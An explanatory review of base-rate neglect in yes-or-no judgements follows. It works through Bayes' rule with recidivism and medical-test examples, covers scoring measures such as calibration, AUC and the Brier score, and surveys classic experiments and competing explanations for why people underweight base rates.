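# Base-rate neglect in judgements of yes-or-no outcomes, and how experiments can reduce it

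## What is a base rate, and how should it affect a judgement about one case?

The base rate of an outcome is the share of cases in a defined group that have the outcome. If police rearrest 11 of every 100 released defendants within two years, the base rate of rearrest in that group is 11%. Doctors call the base rate of a disease its prevalence. Anyone judging a single case, whether a doctor with a test result or a judge with a case file, needs both the base rate and the particulars of the case. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, is the rule for combining the two.

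Since the early 1970s, psychologists have compared people's judgements with the answers that Bayes' rule gives, and many have concluded that people rely too much on the details of the individual case. They call this base-rate neglect, which means giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires or, in the extreme case, ignoring it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports a base rate of 11% for violent rearrest among defendants in Broward County, Florida. Suppose we want to judge whether one of these defendants will be rearrested, and our evidence is that the defendant has a certain kind of criminal record. We will use hypothetical numbers for the evidence: 60% of defendants who go on to be rearrested have such a record, as do 20% of those who are not rearrested.

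The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurs, divided by its probability if the outcome does not occur. Here it is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. For a medical test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains. The strength of the evidence depends only on this ratio, so a record found in 30% of one group and 10% of the other would be equally strong evidence.

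The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The base rate gives prior odds of 0.11 / 0.89, or about 0.124. Multiplying these by 3 gives posterior odds of about 0.371. Odds are converted to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, so the posterior probability, which is the probability of rearrest after combining the base rate with the evidence, is 0.371 / 1.371, or about 27%.

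A head count gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such defendants, 110 go on to be rearrested and 890 do not. The record appears in 66 of the 110 and in 178 of the 890, which makes 244 people with the record, and 66 out of 244 is 27%. The record is three times as common among the rearrested, but the others outnumber them eight to one. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, work a medical problem with the same 60% and 20% and a base rate of 10%, using the longer version of the rule that psychologists usually print:

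0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

In odds this is 1/9 times 3, or 1/3, which is again 25%.

Someone who ignores the 11% and starts from even odds, 1 to 1, would multiply by 3 and get odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. That is 48 percentage points too high, and the error comes entirely from the starting point, because the person has read the evidence correctly. In a group where half the defendants are rearrested, 75% would be right. Ignoring a base rate therefore does little harm when it is near one half and a great deal when the outcome is rare or nearly universal.

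Neglect can also be partial. We can express this by raising the prior odds to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying, where 1 gives the base rate full weight and 0 gives it none. A power of 0.5 gives odds of √0.124 × 3, or about 1.05, which is a probability of 51%.

### From a risk estimate to a yes or no

A risk estimate is a stated probability, such as a 27% chance that a defendant will be rearrested. A binary prediction is a yes or no answer to whether the defendant will be rearrested. A risk estimate can be turned into a binary prediction, but not the other way round, because a "no" might stand for 27% or for 2%. Lin and colleagues asked participants for probabilities and left exactly 50% off the scale, so that every answer could count as a yes or a no.

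A wrong "yes" is a false positive and a wrong "no" is a false negative. If the probability of rearrest is p, the expected harm of saying "yes" is (1 − p) times the harm of a false positive, and the expected harm of saying "no" is p times the harm of a false negative. When the two errors are equally harmful, "yes" has the lower expected harm only if p is above 50%.

The posterior probability passes 50% when the posterior odds exceed 1. With prior odds of 0.124, that requires a likelihood ratio above 0.89 / 0.11, or about 8.1, so a ratio of 3 is far too low. If 60% of rearrested defendants have the record, the record alone justifies a "yes" only if fewer than about 7.4% of the other defendants have it. Someone who starts from even odds says "yes" on any evidence with a ratio above 1.

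The threshold changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. If the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold equals the harm of a false positive divided by the combined harm of a false positive and a false negative. If missing a rearrest is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%, and the defendant at 27% becomes a "yes". If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, for example because it keeps a harmless person in jail, the threshold rises to 75% and the likelihood ratio has to exceed 24.

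Surgeons face this choice with ovarian tumours. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a commonly recommended threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. Whether a "yes" about the defendant in the example is a mistake therefore depends on how much weight we give each kind of error, but an estimate of 75% is wrong under any weighting.

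### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

The table scores four ways of judging the same 1,000 defendants, including those without the record. The absence of a record has a likelihood ratio of one half (40% over 80%), and Bayes' rule gives these defendants a 6% probability of rearrest (44 rearrests among 756 people).

| Method | Estimate with the record | Estimate without it | Accuracy at a 50% threshold | AUC | Average Brier score |
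|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule from the base rate | 27% | 6% | 89% | 0.70 | 0.090 |
| 11% for everyone | 11% | 11% | 89% | 0.50 | 0.098 |
| 0% for everyone | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0.50 | 0.110 |
| Bayes' rule from even odds | 75% | 33% | 78% | 0.70 | 0.203 |

Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out right. Always answering "no" scores 89% without using the case files, because 89% of the defendants are not rearrested. The ideal reasoner also answers "no" for everyone and scores 89%, because neither 27% nor 6% reaches the threshold. The person who starts from even odds answers "yes" for all 244 defendants with the record, is wrong about 178 of them, and scores 78%, which is worse than always answering "no".

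Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, applied this to the tests that clinical psychologists use, arguing that an efficient test must allow more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. This is hard to achieve when the outcome is rare. In the Florida data with the 11% base rate, a widely used risk-assessment algorithm was only about as accurate as predicting that nobody would be rearrested. Accuracy is still a popular measure. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and its applications, and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three.

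Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives people a 27% chance of an outcome, about 27% of them have it. The even-odds forecaster is badly calibrated because their estimates average 43.5% in a group where 11% are rearrested. A forecaster who gives everyone in that group 11% is perfectly calibrated, but those estimates don't show which defendants are riskier.

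This ability to rank positive cases above negative ones is called discrimination. Researchers often measure it by the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen defendant who was not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

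Bayes' rule gives an AUC of 0.70 whether it starts from the base rate or from even odds, because both sets of estimates rank defendants with a record above those without. AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, not on their level. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every estimate of a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. An experimenter who measured only AUC would therefore not detect base-rate neglect in the example. The neglect could show up in AUC if the defendants came from several groups with different base rates, since ignoring those differences would put some defendants in the wrong order.

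### Scoring a probability

Probabilities are harder to mark than yes-or-no answers, because an estimate of a 27% chance of rearrest is neither right nor wrong if the defendant is rearrested. The usual solution is to pay participants by a proper scoring rule, under which they expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe.

The Brier score is the best-known basis for one. It is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. An experimenter might pay one dollar minus the score. For an estimate of 27%, the score is 0.27², or 0.073, if the defendant is not rearrested, and 0.73², or 0.533, if the defendant is. Weighted by their probabilities, these give an expected score of 0.197. A participant who believes 27% but reports 75% can expect 0.43, and one who rounds down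 to 0% can expect 0.27. In general, someone who believes p and reports q can expect a score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is out of the participant's hands. The second vanishes only when the report equals the belief.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the risk is 27% and the experimenter charges the distance between estimate and outcome instead of its square, reporting 27% costs 0.39 on average and reporting 0% costs 0.27, so a participant earns more by reporting 0%. Paying for correct yes-or-no answers has a related weakness, because a participant earns nothing extra for working out whether the risk is 27% or 6%.

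The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so it can be split into two parts. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes these as calibration loss, which better-adjusted probabilities would remove, and refinement loss, which would remain. The even-odds forecaster's total of 0.203 consists of 0.113 calibration loss and 0.090 refinement loss. The ideal reasoner scores 0.090 with the same evidence, so the forecaster's extra 0.113 comes from ignoring the base rate.

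One drawback of the score is that its size depends on the base rate. Predicting the base rate for everyone scores 0.098 when that rate is 11% and 0.25 when it is 50%, so comparisons are safest on the same set of cases. Flores and colleagues show that the score amounts to averaging a decision-maker's losses over every threshold from 0 to 1, weighted equally. Some medical statisticians object that this includes thresholds no clinician would consider, and Flores and colleagues answer with a version restricted to a plausible range.

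### Which group's base rate?

The 11% describes a group, and every defendant belongs to many groups. Suppose the rate is 11% among all defendants in the county, 20% among men under 25 and 6% among people facing a first charge. A 22-year-old man facing a first charge belongs to all three groups, and none of the three figures is simply his base rate. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and it has no general solution. A narrower group resembles the individual more closely, but its rate is less certain because it contains fewer people, and the narrowest group contains only the man himself.

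A forecaster can use the narrowest group that still has enough cases for a stable rate, but must then avoid counting the same fact twice. In the example, 27% is already the base rate for defendants with the record. Multiplying the odds by 3 "because of the record" would count the record again, raising the probability to 53% and turning a justified "no" into an unjustified "yes". The likelihood ratio should also come from within the chosen group, since a record may predict the outcome better for older defendants than for younger ones.

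An experimenter can avoid most of this by drawing the cases at random from one set and telling participants the rate in that set. A participant who knows nothing else about how the cases were chosen should start from that rate.

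## Do people really ignore base rates?

In several famous experiments, the typical participant answered as if there were no base rate, but in others with the same arithmetic, the typical answer was close to the one Bayes' rule gives. Researchers disagree more about which of these results represent ordinary judgement than about the results themselves.

### Tom W., the engineers and the lawyers

Modern research on base-rate neglect began with Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), which proposed that people predict by resemblance. Asked how likely a man is to be an engineer, people would answer by judging how much he resembles a typical engineer. Resemblance does not depend on how many engineers there are, so their answers would ignore the base rate.

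Their first test used a short sketch that described a fictional graduate student, Tom W., as intelligent, orderly, fond of science fiction and not much interested in other people. One group of 69 people estimated what share of American graduate students were in each of nine fields. A second group of 65 ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled the typical student in each. A third group of 114 psychology graduate students ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them.

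The likelihood rankings correlated 0.97 with the resemblance rankings and −0.65 with the estimated base rates. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the first group had estimated that humanities and education had nearly three times as many students (20% against 7%). Strong evidence could have justified that ranking, but the psychology students knew that the sketch came from projective tests, a kind of personality test, and they expected predictions from such tests to be right only 23% of the time.

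Participants had to supply the base rates themselves in Tom's case, but Kahneman and Tversky stated them in the lawyer-engineer experiment. They told 85 participants that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each, and that the five descriptions on the form were drawn at random from the 100. Another 86 participants read the same text with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups judged the same five descriptions and were promised a bonus for estimates close to those of an expert panel.

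One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative man who enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of such a description, but the design makes this unnecessary. The ratio is the same for both groups, so it cancels when we divide one group's posterior odds by the other's:

(70/30 × likelihood ratio) / (30/70 × likelihood ratio) = 5.44

The odds that the person described is an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the group with 70 engineers as in the group with 30, whatever the description. If the correct answer for a description is 50% in the group with 30 engineers, it is 84% in the group with 70. The average answers were 50% for the group with 30 engineers and 55% for the group with 70.

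Participants did use the base rate when they had no other information. For a man drawn at random, with no description, the median answers in the two groups were 30% and 70%, which are correct. Kahneman and Tversky also wrote a deliberately useless description. Dick is 30, married, childless, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues, all of which fits a lawyer as well as an engineer. Such a description has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the answers should have stayed at 30% and 70%, but the median was 50% in both groups.

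Even here, "ignored" slightly overstates the overall result. The five-point difference between the groups was statistically significant, and the two psychologists wrote that participants "largely" ignored the prior probabilities.

### The taxi and the medical test

Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel recount that some critics suspected a detailed personality sketch distracted people from the statistic. The taxicab problem, which Kahneman and Tversky devised in 1972, avoids this objection because it contains no personalities and gives the strength of the evidence as a number. Bar-Hillel's 1977 report *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, which became a journal article in 1980, used a version in which 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. Other versions swap the colours. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says that it was Green. A court finds that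 the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time under such conditions. The task is to estimate the chance that the cab was Green.

The prior odds are 15/85, or 0.176, and the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. The posterior odds are therefore 0.706, which is a probability of 41%. Of 52 people who answered, 36% said exactly 80%, which was also the median answer. Only about 10% gave an answer near 41%. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since most of Bar-Hillel's participants were sitting the entrance exams of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem when they answered.

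The result also did not depend on the wording. In studies that Bar-Hillel reviews, researchers gave variants of the problem to about 350 people. They presented the witness's evidence before the base rate, swapped the colours, changed the base rate to 60% or 50%, made the witness less accurate, and replaced the figures with words such as "most". The median and the most common answer followed the witness every time.

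The error could still come from a tempting inference that has little to do with base rates. People may reason that a witness who is right 80% of the time has an 80% chance of being right on this occasion. This is wrong because a report of "Green" is less trustworthy than a report of "Blue". Out of 100 cabs, this witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Green ones Green, but would also call 17 of the 85 Blue ones Green.

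Bar-Hillel therefore wrote a problem without a witness. In it, 80% of people aged 25 to 35 are married, 20% are single, and the suicide rate is three times as high among single people. Participants estimated how many of 100 suicides in this age group were single people. Bayes' rule gives 43. Of 37 participants, 16 answered 75, which follows from the threefold rate alone, and only six gave an answer between 30 and 50. Some 600 people answered variants of this problem, and the most common answer was always the one reached by ignoring the shares of married and single people.

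Medical training doesn't reliably prevent base-rate neglect. Johnson and Tubau describe a 1978 study in which Casscells and colleagues told physicians that a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and that a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, then asked for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. Among 1,000 people there will be at most one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Only 18% of the physicians gave that answer, while 45% answered 95%. The question didn't say how often the test detects the disease, and 2% assumes that it always does. A less sensitive test would make the correct answer even lower, so 95% is wrong whatever the test's sensitivity.

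### How researchers measure neglect

The lawyer-engineer experiment measures neglect by comparing groups that received different base rates. The taxicab problem measures it by how far people's answers are from the Bayesian answer, which can be calculated only if the likelihood ratio is known. If someone answers 80% when the Bayesian answer is 41%, the error can have several causes, and the size of the gap alone is not enough to tell them apart.

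In *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases*, Branch and Hegdé (2023) asked 23 volunteers to estimate probabilities in four settings, including cancer screening and breath tests for alcohol. They varied the base rate, the error rates and the result of the test, then calculated how much each factor contributed to the differences between answers. No single factor accounted for more than 53% of the variation that their statistical model could explain, and they concluded that the errors cannot be blamed on base-rate neglect alone.

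The economist David Grether introduced a more direct method in 1980. It uses regression, a statistical procedure that finds the weights that best fit a set of answers, and it gives the base rate and the evidence a weight each:

ln(posterior odds) = a + b × ln(prior odds) + c × ln(likelihood ratio)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. The constant a measures any general lean towards one answer. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a = 0 and b = c = 1. The weight b is the exponent on the prior odds in the previous section, so a b below 1 indicates base-rate neglect. When c is below 1, people respond too little to the evidence, which psychologists call conservatism.

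The table shows how the answer changes when the evidence gets full weight and the base rate gets full, half or no weight.

| Problem | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick, with 30 engineers in 100 | 0.429 | 1 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Suicide and marital status | 0.25 | 3 | 43% | 60% | 75% |
| Taxicab | 0.176 | 4 | 41% | 63% | 80% |
| Medical test | 0.001 | 20 | 2% | 39% | 95% |

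Giving the base rate half its proper weight causes a moderate error in Dick's case, but in the medical test it raises the answer from 2% to 39%. When an outcome is very rare, even someone who takes the base rate into account can be wrong by a factor of 20.

The regression also shows why a single answer proves little about the cause of an error. An answer of 80% to the taxicab problem fits someone who ignores the base rate and weighs the witness's evidence correctly (b = 0, c = 1). It equally fits someone who gives the base rate full weight but overweights the evidence (b = 1, c = 2.25), since 0.176 × 4^2.25 is about 4, the odds equivalent of 80%. To tell these two people apart, an experimenter has to vary both the base rate and the strength of the evidence and see how the answers change.

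### Was the finding overstated?

In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) argued that psychologists had "oversold" the fallacy. He read the literature as showing that people almost always use base rates, and that how much they use them depends on the structure of the task and how people represent it. For example, people give base rates more weight when they learn them through experience, or when the base rates are reliable and more informative than the details of the case. Koehler also doubted that Bayes' rule, applied mechanically, is the right standard for decisions in which people's goals and assumptions are unknown.

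Some of this disagreement is about what counts as neglect. Koehler could cite the five-point difference between the lawyer-engineer groups as use of the base rate because it is above zero, while Kahneman and Tversky could cite it as neglect because Bayes' rule requires a much larger difference. Koehler's claim that people use base rates is therefore compatible with severe underweighting.

Commentaries published with Koehler's article accepted part of its criticism. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996) calls the criticism persuasive but possibly overstated, and defends both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. *Nuancing should not imply neglecting* (1996) agrees that the findings need a more nuanced reading but warns against treating the effects as "explained away".

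*Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988) gave the critics their strongest experimental support. A stated base rate applies to a person only if that person was drawn at random from the group. Earlier experimenters had only told participants that this was so, and it was untrue, because the experimenters had chosen or written the descriptions to fit stereotypes or to be uninformative. A participant who suspected this had some reason to disregard the base rate.

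The three psychologists repeated the lawyer-engineer experiment with 97 students at the University of Constance. About half received the original instructions. For the others, the experimenter laid out ten sheets of paper, marked three with an E for engineer and seven with an L for lawyer (or the reverse), folded them and shook them in an urn. The student drew one and read the description on it.

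The average answers in the two base-rate groups differed by 9.8 percentage points among students who only read about the draw and by 17.3 points among those who made the draw. Gigerenzer and colleagues converted these differences into an index, where 0 means complete neglect of base rates and 1 means answers that follow Bayes' rule. The index rose from 0.35 to 0.63. For the description of Dick, the difference between the groups rose from 1.2 to 17.8 points.

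These results show that presentation matters a great deal, but not that neglect disappears, because answers after a visible draw were still about 10 points from the Bayesian prediction on average. The conditions also differed in other ways. Students who drew from the urn took part individually, while the others sat in small groups, and ten sheets of paper are easier to picture than 100 descriptions.

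Even the students who had only read about the draw shifted by about twice as much as Kahneman and Tversky's participants. Gigerenzer and colleagues attributed this to their descriptions, four of which came from friends of real engineers and lawyers and were less stereotyped. If a description fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, changing the number of engineers from 30 to 70 raises the correct answer under Bayes' rule from 43% to 80%. If it fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers, the correct answer rises only from 93% to 99%. A small difference in percentage points can therefore be correct when the evidence is very strong, which is a good reason to compare odds instead. But this does not justify the original answers about Dick, which should have differed by 40 points because his description was worthless as evidence.

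In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues replaced the professions with football. Students learned how many games a German team had won in a 34-game season, for instance 10, and the half-time score of a game drawn at random from that season. They estimated the probability that the team had won that game. The problem had the same structure as the one about professions, but football fans revise their expectations in this way every week. The students' judgements were indistinguishable from Bayesian ones, which means that the base rate had its full effect. Their estimates were not necessarily all accurate, because nobody told them how strongly a half-time lead predicts a win.

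Critics have also pointed out that each participant in the classic design saw several descriptions but only one base rate, which may have suggested that the descriptions were what mattered. A within-subject design, in which each participant sees several base rates, could remove any neglect caused by this imbalance. But it could also hint at what the experimenter wants to study, and so lead participants to use base rates they would otherwise ignore.

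The design seems to matter less than either side might expect. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an earlier lawyer-engineer experiment from their own group in which the two designs gave practically the same result. *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (Kopp, 2025) analyses a 1988 experiment in which 48 people each solved 12 problems, with base rates that varied between 10% and 20%. Even with this variation, their answers to the standard taxicab problem with one witness averaged 60%, while the correct answers under Bayes' rule averaged 38%.

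People also neglect base rates outside the narrow set of problems that most studies use. Those problems combine a very low base rate with a test that detects nearly every case and raises few false alarms. In *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, Stengård, Juslin and colleagues (2022) tested people on a much wider range of problems and found the same pattern. This result counts against the idea that researchers had produced the neglect through their choice of numbers. But participants differed greatly in how much they neglected the base rate.

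### What averages hide

Stengård and colleagues found two clusters of participants. One ignored the base rate almost entirely, and the other took almost full account of it. The average weight given to the base rate in such a sample lies between the clusters and may not describe any individual participant.

An accurate average can be just as misleading. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people answer the taxicab problem with 15%, the base rate, and the other 40 answer with 80%, the witness's accuracy. Their average is 41%, the Bayesian answer, even though none of them combined the two numbers.

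The experiment that Kopp analyses had a similar result. Participants solved taxicab problems and also urn problems that had the same structure. In the urn problems, most urns are one colour and a few are another. Someone picks an urn and draws a ball from it, and the ball's colour is evidence about the urn's colour. The average answer was 38%, almost exactly what Bayes' rule gives. The table shows how many individual answers fell within three percentage points of each given figure.

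| Answer close to | Urn problem, one ball | Taxicab problem, one witness |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate alone | 35% of participants | 23% |
| The Bayesian answer | 29% | 2% |
| The accuracy of the evidence alone | 25% | 60% |
| None of these | 10% | 15% |

Fewer than a third of participants gave roughly the Bayesian answer to the urn problem. Another version of the problem confirmed that the average answer had been accurate partly by luck. When the evidence was three balls instead of one, all pointing to the rarer kind of urn, the correct answer rose to 88%, but the average answer stayed at 36%. These participants were giving too little weight to the evidence, and with a single ball their errors had happened to cancel out.

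The table is evidence against there being two fixed types of people. The same 48 people solved both problems. Twenty-nine followed the witness in the taxicab problem and only 12 followed the ball in the urn problem, so at least 17 must have changed their approach.

People's own reports also suggest that only a minority combine the base rate with the description. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked their students how they had reached their answers. Among those who had only read about the draw, about 22% described some way of combining the two, 26% said they had judged by resemblance alone, and 42% said they had used the base rate only when the description did not settle the matter. Among students who had made the draw, the share who described combining the two rose to about 32%. The reports fitted the answers well. Students who said they used only the base rate gave averages of 30% and 70%, while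 those who said they relied on resemblance gave 46% and 54%.

An answer that follows the base rate is not always a sign of good reasoning, either. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* reports an experiment in which the base rate and a stereotype pointed to different answers. Participants followed the base rate in 46% of cases. They still followed it in 26% of cases when the problems were altered so that it was not a valid guide. Those who followed valid base rates most often also tended to follow the invalid ones, so some people who appear to reason statistically may simply prefer answers that match a statistic.

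### How much weight does the base rate get?

The amount of neglect can change even when the numbers stay the same. Bar-Hillel kept the 15% and the 80% of the taxicab problem but changed the story. In one version, a pumping station has two motors, one of which caused 15% of past breakdowns. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time indicates that motor. The median answer was 40%. In another version, an injured pedestrian replaces the witness and heard an intercom in the cab, and 80% of Green cabs but only 20% of Blue cabs have intercoms. The median was 48%. Some other stories worked less well. Across seven versions of these two kinds, the medians ranged from 38% to 75%, with an overall median of 60%.

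The table converts these results into Grether's weight b. For the unknown man and for Dick, the calculation compares the groups with 30 and 70 engineers. For the other problems, it assumes that people gave the evidence full weight.

| Task | Typical answer | Bayesian answer | Implied weight on the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man drawn at random, no description (Kahneman and Tversky) | 30% and 70% | 30% and 70% | 1.0 |
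| Dick, draw only described (Gigerenzer and colleagues) | 60% and 61% | 30% and 70% | 0.03 |
| Dick, participant makes the draw (Gigerenzer and colleagues) | 56% and 73% | 30% and 70% | 0.5 |
| Taxicab with a witness (Bar-Hillel) | 80% | 41% | 0 |
| Taxicab with an intercom (Bar-Hillel) | 48% | 41% | 0.8 |
| Two motors (Bar-Hillel) | 40% | 41% | 1.0 |

These figures are rough because they come from group means and medians, which hide differences between individuals. They are still hard to reconcile with a general rule that people ignore base rates, or with one that people use them properly. The evidence supports the narrower claim that people often give a stated base rate too little weight once they have information about the individual case, and that the size of this error depends heavily on the task and the person. An experimenter cannot assume that a weight from the taxicab problem holds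 for judgements about defendants or patients.

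## Why do people give base rates too little weight?

Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations for base-rate neglect. A good one has to explain both why people neglect base rates and why they do so much more in some tasks than in others. The choice between explanations matters to experimenters because they imply different remedies.

### Judging by resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge an outcome's probability by how closely the case resembles a typical example of that outcome, a heuristic they called representativeness. This explanation fits their own results well, both the rankings of Tom W.'s likely field and the 50% estimates about Dick.

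The taxicab problem is harder to explain by resemblance because it contains no personality. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, extend the idea to evidence, which can resemble a hypothesis as a green ball resembles an urn full of mostly green balls. A report of a "Green" cab likewise resembles a Green cab. But people also neglected the base rate in Bar-Hillel's problem about suicide and marital status, where nothing resembles anything else. Resemblance also cannot explain why answers about Dick moved towards the base rate when students drew the descriptions from an urn themselves, since his description stayed the same.

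If resemblance is the cause, a remedy has to change the description, for example by removing details that fit a stereotype. Stating the base rate more clearly should do little. Warning people that the description is unreliable may not be enough either, because the psychology students who judged Tom W. already distrusted the tests his description was based on and still relied on it.

### Reading a probability backwards

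People may also confuse the probability of the evidence given the outcome with the probability of the outcome given the evidence, a mistake psychologists call the inverse fallacy. Someone making this mistake might hear that 80% of women with breast cancer have a positive mammogram and conclude that 80% of women with a positive mammogram have breast cancer. The two figures can be very different. Nearly all professional basketball players are tall, for example, but very few tall people play basketball professionally.

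Many of the typical wrong answers fit this explanation, including the 80% in the taxicab problem. They also fit other explanations, as the best-known mammogram problem shows. In it, 1% of women have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer test positive. Bayes' rule gives 7.8%. Three different mistakes lead to much higher answers:

- Copying the detection rate gives 80%.
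- Starting from even odds, but weighing the evidence correctly, gives 89%.
- Subtracting the false positive rate from the detection rate gives 70%.

In *When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?*, McNair and Feeney (2014) report that most participants in a 1995 study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage answered between 70% and 90%. All three mistakes give answers in that range, so these answers don't show which one a participant made. The taxicab problem is even less informative, because copying the witness's accuracy and starting from even odds both give exactly 80%. To tell those two mistakes apart, an experimenter needs a test whose two error rates differ.

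Inversion cannot be the whole explanation. The most common answer to the suicide problem was 75%, even though the problem contains no probability of 75% that people could have inverted.

For people who do invert probabilities, the obvious remedy is to tell them how common the outcome is among cases with the evidence. If they read that "of the 103 women who test positive, 8 have cancer", they already have the probability they need and have nothing to invert.

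### Statistics without a cause

Some psychologists think that people reason well about causes and badly about statistics with no apparent cause. According to Krynski's (2006) doctoral thesis, *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning*, people first build a mental model of what causes what, then attach the given numbers to its parts, and finally work out the answer. In the mammogram problem, they know that cancer causes positive results, so the base rate of cancer has a place in the model. The false positive rate doesn't fit into the model because it describes positive results that nothing seems to cause. People then have to guess how to use it, perhaps by subtracting it from the detection rate.

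Krynski tested this on MIT students and airport passengers. Everyone read that 2% of women at a screening have breast cancer and that most women with breast cancer test positive. One group also read that a woman without cancer has a 6% chance of a positive result. The other read that 6% of women without cancer have a harmless cyst that looks like a tumour on the X-ray and so produces a positive result. The arithmetic is the same in both versions, and a woman who tests positive has about a 25% chance of having cancer.

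When the problem mentioned the cyst, 31 of 79 people answered correctly and three gave an answer typical of base-rate neglect. When it didn't, 16 of 76 answered correctly and 19 gave an answer typical of neglect. Krynski and Tenenbaum published the account in 2007, and McNair and Feeney put accuracy in that paper's first experiment at about 45% with a cause and 25% without one. In the 2007 paper's second experiment, 1% of women had cancer and the test detected 80% of cases. One group read that 15% of women without cancer test positive, while the other read that 30% of women have a benign cyst and that half of those women test positive. Accuracy was about 15% in the first group and 45% in the second. Across both experiments, about 30% of answers showed neglect when no cause was given, compared with under 10% when one was.

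Both of Krynski's versions used the same sentence to state the base rate of cancer. Changing only the explanation of the false positives almost eliminated answers that looked like base-rate neglect. Some of what researchers count as neglect may therefore come from trouble with the false-positive rate.

Beliefs about causes can also change what the correct answer is. Suppose a woman in Krynski's problem has a second positive mammogram, and that the test always detects cancer. If false positives are random, a second one is unlikely, and her probability of cancer rises from 25% to about 85%. If a cyst causes them, the same cyst will cause another, and the probability stays at 25%. *The role of causal models in multiple judgments under uncertainty* reports two studies of this situation, in which participants treated false positives without an apparent cause as random.

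Later work has found a smaller benefit from naming a cause. McNair and Feeney noticed that Krynski and Tenenbaum's second experiment gave the cyst group four statistics and the other group three, so they gave both groups the same figures. In their first experiment, 64 people each solved eight problems, some of them while also doing another task. Naming a cause did not produce more correct answers, although there was some evidence that it reduced neglect. Two further experiments without the extra task found more correct answers when a cause was named, but fewer than Krynski and Tenenbaum had found. McNair and Feeney suggest that some populations may be better at these problems than others.

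In *Effects of causal structure and evidential impact on probabilistic reasoning*, Konuk, Navarre and Mascarenhas (2024) object that mentioning the cyst changes more than the causal story. A positive mammogram is evidence against "no cancer" but strong evidence for "benign cyst". If people report how strongly the evidence supports each possibility instead of its probability, mentioning the cyst would improve their answers even if they ignored causes.

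Their own experiment separated the two ideas with a story about an ancient village, in which 100 men were chosen for a parade and 50 of them were then chosen as leaders. Participants judged the probability that a leader was young. In both versions of the story, 30 of the 50 leaders were young, so the correct answer was 60%. In one version, the parade had 40 young men and 60 older ones, and the selection of leaders favoured the young. In the other, the parade had 70 young men and 30 older ones, and the selection of leaders favoured the old. Someone who ignored the make-up of the parade would answer about 69% in the first version and 39% in the second.

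Konuk and colleagues also varied whether age had influenced each selection. In the first, either a priestess preferred one age group or a blindfolded child drew names. In the second, the men either threw darts at a bull, a task in which age made a difference, or planted staffs that a bull might trample at random. Among the 352 participants analysed, people gave the base rate too little weight even when it had a cause, and they relied more heavily on the evidence when the evidence had a cause. This happened even though everyone saw a diagram on which they could have counted the 30 young leaders and the 20 older ones.

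Two online experiments with 799 participants varied whether personality affected occupation. Participants judged people's jobs from a description and a base rate, for example that 995 of 1,000 people were lawyers. Some imagined a society whose government assigns jobs by personality test, and others imagined one whose government assigns them at random. When the description and the base rate pointed to different jobs, participants followed the base rate more often if jobs were assigned at random. This shows that people can set a description aside, but not that they care about causes in particular. Under random assignment, personality is no evidence of a person's job, so Bayes' rule also requires people to follow the base rate.

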